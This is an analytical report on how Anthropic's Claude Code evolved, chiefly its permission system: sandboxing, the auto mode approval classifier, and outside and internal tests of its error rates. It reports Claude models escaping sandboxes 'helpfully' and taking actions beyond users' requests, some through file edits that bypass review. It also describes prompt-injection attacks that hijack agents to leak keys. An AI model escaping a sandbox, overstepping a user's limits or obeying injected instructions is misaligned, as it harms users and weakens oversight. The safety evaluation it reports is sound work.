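Sometimes users came up with the workaround themselves. According to BestHub's *Why Traditional PM Assumptions Are Dead*, a summary of the essay, people building web apps with Claude Code were switching to Chrome by hand. Hiller adds that they were copying instructions from one tool to the other. The team took this as a sign of a missing feature and connected Claude Code directly to Chrome.

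Not every company can follow Wu's advice as easily as Anthropic. AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Head of Claude Code Product* points out that her approach is easy to hold "when you're the company making the models". A start-up that builds on someone else's model has to pay for the extra tokens, and the next model release might make its whole product unnecessary. Wu did quote product managers at other companies, including Bihan Jiang of Decagon, who told her that work which once took weeks to get in front of customers now took a couple of hours. That is evidence that other companies can prototype quickly, but not that they can afford to throw away as much as Anthropic does.

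The essay is also weak evidence that Wu invented the method. She described "do the simple thing that works" as a principle of every team at Anthropic. Yan's team followed a similar routine on Managed Agents, a service for running agents in the cloud. Yan built agents with unfinished versions of the service and changed its design several times as a result. She thought even weeks of document review would not have revealed the same problems.

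### Checking the 41-fold figure

Wu supported her argument with figures from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Hiller and BestHub report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the first version of Claude Code, could complete software tasks that take a person 21 minutes. Sixteen months later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take nearly 12 hours. Both reports call this a 41-fold improvement.

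The numbers don't match. Twelve hours is about 34 times as long as 21 minutes, and a 41-fold rise would mean about 14 hours and 20 minutes. According to the changelog in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes these measurements, METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 and corrected a mistake in its calculations on 3 March, about two weeks before the essay appeared. So somebody may have updated the 12-hour figure but kept a ratio based on the earlier figure.

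The phrase "can complete" is also misleading, because METR's time horizon is the length of task at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for 12 hours. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the result. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, since someone who already knew the codebase would often be faster.

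The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if the 21 minutes were exact, the improvement could have been anywhere from 15-fold to almost 190-fold. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the test had few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them.

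The general trend is more secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Wu's argument depends only on the trend, so the essay would have lost little without the 41-fold figure.

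Both models and the test that produced the numbers are now out of date. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November, it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

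That result fits what Wu told Rachitsky in April, that deciding what to write becomes more valuable as code becomes cheaper to write. Designing a useful evaluation, like choosing a product feature, requires someone to decide what is worth doing when no automatic check can.

### Adding tables to Excalidraw

Wu also ran a small test of her own, asking successive Claude models to add a table tool to Excalidraw, a whiteboard app for drawing diagrams. The early models failed in unpredictable ways, according to AI Productivity, but the latest one succeeded on the first attempt.

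Because the request stays the same, Wu can learn about the model from a different result. The task is also realistic, since the model has to navigate an unfamiliar program and make a new tool work with the existing ones. But one task is a tiny sample, and Wu judged the success of each attempt herself. A model might also do well at tables and badly at another feature that looks equally difficult. Wu told Rachitsky that even ten good evals can help a team define its goal and measure progress, and by that standard the Excalidraw test is a preliminary check.

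A repeated test like this is most useful for deciding when to return to an abandoned idea, as the Claude Code team did with automatic code review. The team tried several times to build a dependable reviewer and released a simpler command along the way. It had kept its earlier prototypes, so it could try each new model in them and see what still went wrong. Only the models available by early 2026 were good enough for a full version, which sends several review agents through the codebase at once and combines their findings into a list of problems to fix. The team came to require that pull requests pass this review before merging.

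The early Excalidraw failures were also unpredictable. The team can leave out a feature if the model always fails at the task, but a model that succeeds half the time may look impressive in a demo and then let users down. When Claude changed a website and ran automated tests without opening the page, Wu would ask it why. The answer might be that an instruction was confusing, or that Claude had left the checking to a subagent and never looked at the result. A model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, but Wu used these answers as leads for improving the harness.

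### Cowork, built in two weeks

Anthropic built Cowork in about two weeks and launched it in January 2026. Employees, including the colleague in finance who fed it spreadsheet data, had been using Claude Code for non-coding work since the prototype, so demand for an office agent already existed. Anthropic also had a working agent that had been in public use for almost a year. It took two weeks to adapt that agent for a new audience, and building one from nothing would have taken far longer.

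Wu used Claude Code when the output was code and Cowork when it was anything else. She connected Cowork to her calendar, email, Slack and stored documents so that it could find relevant information. In April 2026, she used it to make slides for one of her upcoming talks at Anthropic's developer conference. She gave it the points a marketing colleague had suggested and a draft of her own that she disliked, and asked for an outline first. After she decided what to keep, Cowork worked on its own, and by morning she had a 20-page deck in Anthropic's house style. She found it too wordy and sent it back with comments, but said that making it herself would have taken hours.

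Cowork did less well with email. Wu told Rachitsky that teaching it to empty her inbox was taking a lot of time and had not yet succeeded. Minutes earlier, she had said that an automation that works 95 percent of the time has little value, so three months after its launch, Cowork still fell short of her own standard on a common office task. She also thought it was too hard to customise, because users had to know what a "skill" (a set of saved instructions) was, how to give feedback on one, and how to check that Cowork had updated it.

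Wu's interviews don't establish who first proposed Cowork or who decided to build it so quickly. She was responsible for the core product by April, but that doesn't mean she originated it.

### Desktop, web and mobile

Claude Code had also spread well beyond the terminal by then. In October 2025, Wu said that work on new places to use Claude Code began with customer conversations, but in her essay she counted the desktop version among the side quests. Both accounts can be true, since an engineer may build an experiment after hearing what customers want.

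Wu told Rachitsky how she used each version. She used the terminal for one-off coding tasks because new features often arrived there first. She preferred the desktop app for websites, since she could watch a preview of the page change beside the conversation, and she also recommended it to people who found the terminal frightening. The web and mobile versions were for starting tasks away from a computer. She had seen many people walking around outside with their laptops open and tethered to their phones so that Claude wouldn't stop working, which she took as a sign that a product was missing.

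The desktop app's second purpose was to list a user's sessions from the terminal, web and phone as well as its own, which became more important as people ran several agents at once. Anthropic released Anthony Morris's redesign of the app that same month. People other than the head of product often designed features, as Morris did here.

Wu did not see the point of remote control, a feature that lets someone use a phone or web browser to control a Claude Code session running on their own computer. She never needed it, since she started her tasks from her phone and they ran on Anthropic's machines. She told Willison that this was probably because her coding tasks were very easy. She thought everyone else should set up a remote environment too.

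Many of her colleagues loved remote control, though, and the team released it. Users then began telling Wu that in the evenings they plugged in their laptops, opened several sessions, locked the screens and directed Claude from the couch with their phones. She said she now understood the appeal, and the team was investing more in the feature. The team later added "trusted devices", a security option for remote control.

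A product lead who chose features only by her own taste might have rejected remote control, which is a reason to give colleagues' use more weight than her opinion. The case also shows that overlapping features can be worthwhile. Cloud sessions and remote control both let people work from a phone, but remote control keeps the files and tools that a developer has already set up at home. But the team learned this after release from users who liked the feature enough to talk to Wu, and people who tried it and gave up were less likely to do so.

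### Too many features to follow

Around the end of March 2026, Phil Simon, a self-described early adopter of new technology, wrote that he was struggling to keep up with Anthropic. He listed features from "the last few days", including control of a user's computer, projects in Cowork, Claude Code Channels, a new version of memory and auto mode. Ars Technica's *Claude Code's product lead talks usage limits, transparency, and "lean harness"* (2026) called the pace of releases "intense and chaotic at times".

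Wu admitted much of this when Rachitsky asked what the team was giving up, and she named product consistency. A traditional company would plan how its products fitted together and usually offer one for each purpose. Her team sometimes had two versions of an idea that employees liked equally, so it released both to see which the public preferred. New users then had to work out which to use. This is also a limit of the retention bar, which can show that employees like two features but not whether anyone needs both.

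She also recognised that people felt they had to check X every day for the latest change. Users of an ordinary product could ignore it for six months and miss very little, but users of coding agents felt pressure to keep up with an ever faster pace of change. Wu wanted the tools themselves to teach people what they needed to know.

The team's main answer was `/powerup`, a command that introduces Claude Code's most useful features. Wu had previously opposed tutorials because she thought the product should be easy enough to use without them. She changed her mind after many users asked which ten of the hundred or so features they needed. The command helps people find useful features, but the duplicates remain, and any tutorial needs constant updating when new features arrive every few days.

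Wu also told Rachitsky that some products went out less polished than she wished. Releasing a buggy feature would once have kept her awake, she said, but she now accepted it if the bug didn't interfere with professional developers' main work, because the team would hear about it and fix it in the next release. This is hard to reconcile with her statement to Willison in July that unpolished features would fail to meet the internal standard. The standard may have become stricter between the two interviews, or employees may have been more forgiving than the public. By late April, Fortune (2026) had reported that some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions over the quality of Claude Code's work.

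Shortly before the April interview, Anthropic accidentally made Claude Code's source code public. Wu said that a person working with Claude had written a change to how the company packages its releases, and that two layers of human review had failed to catch the mistake. She called it a failure of process and said the team had added safeguards. Because people had reviewed the change twice, the leak doesn't show that the team was moving too fast.

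Wu wrote in her essay that wrong bets waste little effort when a prototype takes an afternoon. This holds only while the prototype stays inside Anthropic, because after release users spend time learning the feature and may come to depend on it, even if it was labeled as possibly temporary. The removals Wu described in her essay and to Rachitsky were mostly of reminders and instructions to the model, which few users would have noticed. She described a clear standard for releasing a feature, but no equivalent rule for withdrawing one that people had started to use.

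## From approving every action to automatic approval, 2025 to 2026

When Wu announced her departure in November 2026, she noted, among other changes, that users had gone from approving each prompt by hand to trusting Claude's judgment by default. Claude Code still asked users before most edits and commands at the start of that year, but by the end, new sessions sent most risky actions to a second model instead. Whether this made the product safer depends largely on how well users had been reviewing those actions.

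### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts protect users who read them, but when prompts come too often, people can stop paying attention and click "approve" out of habit. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue." Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

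Careful users can still have a high approval rate. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, then approving those 97 is correct. Anthropic pointed out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to push back. But users may reject a plan as a matter of taste, which is rarely a reason to reject a routine action such as listing a folder.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, because a Python script can do almost anything the user can. Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter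 of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The Decoder, reporting on another Anthropic study, wrote that about 20 percent of new users' sessions ran on full automatic approval, and that the share rose with experience.

For a large group of users, then, the practical alternative to automatic review was no review.

### Sandboxing

Anthropic made its first big reduction in permission prompts in October 2025 with sandboxing, which it described in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. Claude Code runs commands inside the sandbox, where they can do little damage, instead of asking the user whether each one is safe.

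The sandbox limits file and network access. Claude can read and change files in the project folder but can't modify anything outside it. Network traffic has to pass through a separate program, which connects only to approved addresses and prompts the user to approve new ones. The operating system enforces these limits, so they also apply to any program that a command starts.

Anthropic said the sandbox needed limits on both file and network access. Its main worry was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent that reads it. A hijacked agent could read the user's private keys and send them out if it had no network limit, or escape the sandbox and then reach the network if it had no file limit.

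A command such as `npm test` can run inside the sandbox without a prompt. Anthropic said that sandboxing cut prompts by 84 percent in its own use, but did not describe how it measured this. In the same announcement it released Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in a sandbox on a remote machine. The user's GitHub credentials stay outside that sandbox, and a separate service adds them only after checking that Claude is pushing to the right branch.

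David Dworken and Oliver Weller-Davies wrote the announcement, which lists "Catherine Wu" as one of six contributors. The credit connects her to the release but doesn't show what she did on the feature.

Sandboxes also take work to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability and many ordinary tasks need access to the network or other parts of the machine. A sandbox has no information about what the user wants, so if it permits connections to GitHub, it permits uploads the user forbade as well as those the user asked for.

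Anthropic kept fixed limits when it moved to automatic approval. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company still argues that safety depends on hard limits on files, network and execution, and that prompts and safeguards in the model are not enough on their own. One reason is that better models aren't necessarily less risky. They make fewer obvious errors, but Anthropic has found that they are better at reaching a goal by unexpected routes, and it has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox.

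### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, a second model handles approvals instead of the user. Suppose a developer asks Claude to fix a bug and then types "push this to GitHub". Pushing uploads the saved changes to a copy of the code that colleagues may share. Claude proposes the command `git push`, and Claude Code runs a series of checks on it in a fixed order.

In auto mode, Claude Code first checks the user's own rules. A rule that denies `git push` stops the command immediately, and a narrow rule that allows it usually lets it through. Claude Code ignores very broad allow rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

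Next, it approves read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. Anthropic reasons that developers can inspect and reverse these edits with version control, software that records changes to a codebase.

Everything else, including a `git push` that no rule covers, goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. This was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first and Sonnet 5 by November 2026. It receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the commands Claude has proposed. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, which could sway it toward a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which could contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic gave it more information, it was worse at catching Claude going too far. When given only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

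The classifier works in two stages to save time and money. The first stage gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block uncertain cases. The second stage runs only if the first answer is to block, and the classifier then reasons through the case before deciding.

In this example, the user asked for the push, so the classifier should allow it. If the user had written "don't push", it should block the same command. Wu, Shihipar and Willison (2026) point out in *Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture* that a standing permission for `git push` would treat the two requests alike. Shihipar told Willison that Claude often tries to be helpful by doing something he ruled out, and auto mode stops it.

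When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the job, as it does when a user refuses. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A separate filter scans the text Claude reads from files, web pages and tools, and adds a warning when something looks like an injected instruction.

Claude Code doesn't save "don't push" as a rule, though. The classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation before each decision, so it can be lost when Claude Code summarises a long session. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule. A force push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, stays blocked if the user says only "you can force-push", because the user also has to name the branch.

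### From internal use to the default

Wu told Willison that Anthropic's staff had used auto mode since January 2026. Anthropic released it publicly on 24 March as a research preview for customers on the Team plan, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic presented it as a safer choice for people who were skipping all permission checks, but still recommended running it in an isolated environment. All users had access by 10 July.

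On 14 August, less than five months after the preview, auto mode became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, unless a user or administrator had chosen another. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps. By late November, current versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, but scripts that ran Claude Code unattended still started in Manual.

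Wu's role in setting the goal is clearer than her role in the design. She told Rachitsky in April that the aim was to get professional developers safely to zero prompts, and in July she argued publicly for auto mode. But she credited Anthropic's alignment and safeguards teams with helping to build the tests and prepare the internal rollout. John Hughes, who wrote the company's technical account, thanked ten colleagues but not Wu. She and Cherny are among the fifteen people thanked in the August article on the new default.

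### The first error rates

In its technical account, Anthropic measured how often the classifier stopped harmless actions (false blocks) and how often it let dangerous ones through (misses). When run on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent, so the second stage removes most of the false blocks.

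The most realistic test of how often the classifier missed overreach used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them, or 17 percent, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The classifier also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might have treated a request to "clean up the PR" as consent to a force push. Anthropic had tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

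Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action. It said auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### Wu's claim about human reviewers

Wu went further on stage with Willison in July. Willison said he knew about prompt injection but still mostly ran Claude Code with its checks off, and felt guilty about it. He had recently started to use auto mode but didn't understand it well enough to know how safe it was. Wu replied that almost everyone at Anthropic used it. She said the company had thousands of evals, had hired outside testers to trick Claude Code into harmful actions, and had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

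Willison told her that this was a big claim. She conceded that auto mode "doesn't catch 100% of things", but said that for the main concerns, such as prompt injection and data theft, "the risks are far lower than the average human reviewer". She promised to publish evals in the coming weeks.

They appeared on 7 August, in the article announcing the new default. The most direct test of her claim was a study of 1,053 paid testers, whom Anthropic recruited through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

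Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about one in twenty. Adding a typical tester as a second check after the classifier would therefore have helped very little on these commands.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is the clearest evidence of approval fatigue in Anthropic's data, because approving these commands was always wrong.

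The study probably understates how well people do on their own projects. The testers were working on someone else's, so a deleted file would not have affected them, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Anthropic also did not report a rate of false blocks from this study, and a checker that blocks everything would score 100 percent. Still, more attentive developers could score several times higher than the testers' 13.6 percent and remain below the classifier's 89 percent.

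Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task, and because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary one.

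Two outside organisations tested attacks at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used some of Apollo's findings to strengthen the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent, and the improvement also held for attacks Anthropic had never seen. A 7 percent miss rate after the fixes is hard to reconcile with Wu's statement that every issue the testers found had been addressed.

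Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts worked against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's equivalent setting. But only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against the Claude models with no checks, so most of the protection came from the models themselves, and the test can't show how much auto mode added. OpenAI had released a new version of its checker by the time the results appeared.

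Wu kept her promise, and the human study supports her claim for obviously dangerous commands. But her claim was specifically about prompt injection and data theft, and Anthropic's published attack tests for those included no human reviewers for comparison. Her claim was also about the average reviewer. It is easy to do better than someone who approves 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands, and Anthropic has published no comparison with careful reviewers. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

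Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, responded the next day. He accepted that automatic review was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but noted that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He worried more about prompt injection, where he wanted more independent confirmation. He described a malicious software package whose setup instructions look entirely ordinary, and he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would recognise the danger. The objection is a good one because the classifier judges the command and the user's request, and here both look normal. Willison decided to put more effort into keeping agents away from data and tools that could do harm, as a sandbox does.

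### An illustration with 200 actions

As an illustration, suppose that Claude proposes 200 actions in a long session, that each needs approval, and that five are harmful. Real sessions almost certainly contain fewer harmful actions. The human catches 13.6 percent of harmful actions and the classifier 89 percent, as in the August study. The classifier also blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, as in Anthropic's test on employees' sessions.

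| | Tired human in Manual | Classifier in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts the user must answer | 200 | Usually none |
| Harmful actions stopped, of 5 | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Harmful actions missed, of 5 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Harmless actions blocked, of 195 | Not measured | 0.8 |

Over 100 sessions like this, the human would miss about 430 harmful actions and the classifier would miss 55. The human might miss even more, since three-quarters of the prompts come after the fiftieth, when the testers' catch rate had fallen to around 5 percent. If the classifier missed 17 percent, as it did on the 52 real cases, it would miss 85.

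The user also gets 200 fewer interruptions. When the classifier blocks something, Claude normally tries another approach on its own, so a needless block delays the work but doesn't stop it. A reviewer who stayed alert for all 200 prompts and caught every harmful action would be safer than the classifier, but would have to read 40 prompts for each harmful action caught.

### Independent tests on ambiguous requests

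The example uses error rates that Anthropic measured itself. Researchers outside the company have tested auto mode on harder material and found much higher error rates.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported the first such test. The researchers wrote 128 deliberately vague requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster or deleting old branches. A user might ask Claude to deal with "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similarly named jobs belonging to other people. For each request, the researchers had a fixed list of what Claude was allowed to act on.

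Claude made or attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something off the list. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81 percent. Ji and colleagues stress that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent. Anthropic's figure came from ordinary work, while their test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. A Claude model did most of the labelling, though a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44.

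Part of the problem was that many of the actions never reached the classifier. More than a third of the changes were direct file edits, which auto mode approves without review if the file is in the project folder. In one case, the classifier blocked a command to cancel someone else's job, but deleting the job's entry from a file that listed all the jobs would have had the same effect. Claude edited files because the test system often lacked the usual command, not to evade the check. Anthropic's assumption that users can reverse edits through version control holds better for source code than for a file that controls running systems. In November 2026, auto mode still approved most edits in the project folder without review.

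The classifier also allowed 70 percent of the forbidden actions it reviewed and blocked 32 percent of the permitted ones. Anthropic had listed a vague request to "cancel my job" among the cases auto mode was designed to handle, but in this test auto mode stopped only 15 of 32 attempts to cancel jobs outside the user's request.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 requests on newer software for their paper *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions, or 54 percent, and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones, or 37 percent. Its rivals approved larger shares of forbidden actions, with Codex approving 78 of 84 and Alibaba's Qwen Code 28 of 35. Claude Code's 54 percent is a rough figure because it is based on only 24 cases. When the researchers submitted the same actions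 again, the classifier missed 10 one time and 16 another.

At these rates, the classifier in the 200-action example would miss nearly three of the five harmful actions and block about 71 harmless ones. It would reach the limit of twenty blocks well before the end, and approval prompts would return. That would happen only if every action were as ambiguous as those in the test, which is unlikely in normal coding. Nobody has given these requests to human reviewers either, so it is unknown whether people would do better.

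Yang and colleagues also found that, across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, a user asked for old files to be deleted without saying that this meant only their own files. When the researchers added one sentence stating the limits, Claude Code's misses on the same actions fell to 8 percent and its false blocks to 2 percent. After they reran the tasks from the start with the limits stated, they found that none of the three agents attempted a forbidden action.

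A more powerful classifier didn't help in the same way. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the classifier, misses fell to one in 24, but only because Opus refused to answer any request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The added sentences came from the test's own answer key, so they were always correct and complete. Real users will leave things out, often because they don't know what else is on the system. The study also didn't test attackers who adapt to the classifier, so it doesn't answer Willison's main question. But it suggests that many of auto mode's errors on vague requests start before the classifier is involved. A user who answers every prompt can supply a missing limit when Claude is about to cross it, while a user in auto mode has to think of that limit at the beginning.

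## Shorter instructions, fewer tools and Claude Tag, May to September 2026

Anthropic also sets limits for Claude in the system prompt at the start of each session. By the summer of 2026, the Claude Code team had decided that many of these limits were holding back the newest models.

In her Ars Technica interview that May, Wu called the team's goal a "lean harness". Over time, a harness accumulates instructions, reminders and special tools that make up for the model's weaknesses. When a better model no longer has those weaknesses, the additions remain and can get in the way. Wu had made a milder version of this argument in her March essay, quoted by panicdev, which said a workaround "becomes unnecessary complexity when the next model drops". Such complexity mainly burdens the people who maintain the software. By July, she and Shihipar were saying that old instructions could also make Claude's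 work worse.

### Cutting the system prompt

The team had been trimming the prompt for some time. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), an outsider's comparison, found that the prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. Some of the deleted lines looked like quick fixes that the new model no longer needed. In her essay, Wu reported that the team cut another 20 percent with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

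The next cut was far larger. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (24 July 2026), Shihipar wrote that the team had removed over 80 percent of the prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss on our coding ...". Earlier that month, he had told Willison that the cut also applied to Opus 4.8, released in May.

Shihipar illustrated the change with the rule on comments, the notes programmers leave in code for human readers. The old prompt told Claude to write none by default and never more than one short line. The team accepted this rule because older models often wrote incorrect comments, but it was sometimes a bad rule, since some users like comments and very complicated code may need a paragraph of explanation. The new prompt tells Claude to write code that reads like the code around it and to "match its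 comment density, naming, and idiom".

Strict rules could also contradict one another. The team read records of employees' sessions and found single requests that told Claude both to "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, the saved skills and the user's message disagreed. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder. Shihipar told Willison that Claude responds very strongly to prohibitions, so it finds it especially confusing when a user later asks for the opposite.

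The team removed examples for a different reason. Models from around Claude Opus 4 did better with many examples, but newer models followed them too closely. Shihipar said that Claude came up with more creative solutions without them. Willison, who often tells people to put examples in their prompts, said this didn't fit his understanding of how prompting works. The team now tries to build such guidance into the design of the tool. For instance, the to-do tool accepts only three task statuses (pending, in progress and completed), and Claude can infer from those how to use the list.

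The team moved some of the 80 percent it cut from the system prompt, putting detailed guidance on code review and on checking finished work into skills, which Claude loads only when it needs them. Advice on using tools had often appeared in both the system prompt and the tool's own description, and the team kept only the one in the description. Anthropic's total instructions therefore shrank by less than 80 percent, and a session in which Claude loads both skills still includes some of the old text. Wu and colleagues point out that the figure covers only the system prompt, so it doesn't mean that a session uses 80 percent fewer tokens or costs 80 percent less.

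Outsiders can't easily check the figure, because Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat product but not for Claude Code. Willison has to intercept the program's messages to read its prompts. When he asked for the prompts to be published officially, Wu said she would note the request and have Claude Tag do it.

OpenAI has reported a stronger result than Anthropic's "no measurable loss". In its advice for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, OpenAI says that leaner system prompts raised scores on a sample of internal coding tests by roughly 10 to 15 percent and reduced total tokens by 41 to 66 percent. Both companies were testing their own products, but they are competitors and give the same advice.

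### An instruction that is right 90 percent of the time

Wu's best example was the old prompt's instruction that Claude always verify changes to the front end, the part of a product that users see. This is usually good advice.

But if a user wants different wording on a button and writes, "just make a quick fix and update the test", starting the whole app to check one phrase would waste the user's time and ignore the request. Wu said the team had found several instructions that were true 90 percent of the time and false in "a real 10% of cases". Claude Code sends the system prompt with every request, so the model receives the same firm instructions in those cases too.

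A rule like this can help one model and hinder another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 of every 100 front-end changes need a check. A model that follows the rule checks all 100, so it makes 10 needless checks. A weaker model without the rule might skip 30 of the 90 necessary checks, so the rule would reduce its mistakes from 30 to 10. A stronger model might misjudge only four of the 100 changes without the rule, so the rule would increase its mistakes from four to 10.

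But this count treats all mistakes as equally bad. A needless check takes a few minutes, while a skipped one can leave users with a broken page. If a skipped check does five times as much damage as a needless one, and all four of the stronger model's mistakes are skipped checks, they do as much damage as 20 needless checks, and the old rule is still better. The team therefore has to know which mistakes a model makes as well as how many.

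Wu's team replaced the order with an explanation that testing the server behind an app usually doesn't reveal what its users will experience, so Claude should run the app when making larger changes. Wu then criticised this wording too, asking what counts as a large change and whether Claude should perhaps also test small ones. She generally advised imagining how a well-intentioned person could misread an instruction, then softening it until it is always accurate.

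This works only if the model has good judgement. Willison objected that it would fail for developers who use cheaper models for simpler jobs. Wu replied that Claude Code now has a different system prompt for each model, and that older ones still get the full version. Those models sometimes needed an instruction repeated, or gave more weight to the end of a long text than to the beginning, so deleting repetitions could have made them less reliable. The harness became simpler for people using the newest models, but Anthropic now had several prompts to maintain and test. Willison also asked whether a strong model could write the extra instructions a small one needs, and Wu said the team had no hard data on that.

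### Fewer tools, or fewer at once

Claude Code's first public version had separate tools for listing folders and searching files, although the model could do both by running shell commands. The team dropped the listing tool in 2025. Cherny told Every that removing redundant tools left "a little less choice for Claude" and less text for it to read. Each tool adds a description to that text.

The search tools lasted longer. According to *Chapter 5*, part of an online comparison of Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic once instructed Claude to "ALWAYS use Grep for search tasks" and forbade the equivalent shell commands. The stated reason was that the tool handled permissions and file access correctly.

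In late April 2026, Anthropic did the reverse in the Mac and Linux versions of Claude Code, removing Grep, which searches the contents of files, and Glob, which searches their names. Claude runs search programs through Bash instead. Anthropic said this made searches faster because Claude no longer needed a separate tool call. Claude can also put several searches into one command instead of waiting for each result before starting the next. Anthropic packages two fast alternatives to the standard search programs inside Claude Code. It didn't remove Grep and Glob from every version, and its reference page for the tools still lists both.

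A dedicated search tool has one advantage over the shell, because it can only search, while a shell command might do almost anything. Claude Code therefore recognises a set of read-only shell commands and runs them without asking the user. With this approach, the team moved some of the complexity from the tools to the permission system.

Claude Code still has a dedicated tool for editing files, even though shell commands can change files too. Wu said the team kept it because it lets Claude Code reliably identify edits and show the proposed changes on a clear approval screen, which new users like. She thought the team could probably remove the tool for people in auto mode without trouble. However, auto mode lets most edits in the project folder through without review, and the classifier would presumably have to judge the same edits if Claude made them with shell commands.

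Shihipar told Willison that the team was moving toward fewer tools, and Wu wanted each tool to have a distinct purpose. But about three weeks later, Shihipar wrote that Claude Code now had many more tools than before. Both statements can be true because Claude Code no longer loads every tool's full description at the start. Claude has to search for some descriptions when it needs them, so the number of tools it must consider at once can fall while the total rises.

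### Testing the shorter prompt

Shihipar said tool design is closer to biology than physics, since the team has to try a change and observe how the model responds. To test the prompt, the team ran a set of outside evals it trusted and a larger set of its own on each new model. Wu said the team would replace Opus 4.8 with Fable only if Fable was strictly better.

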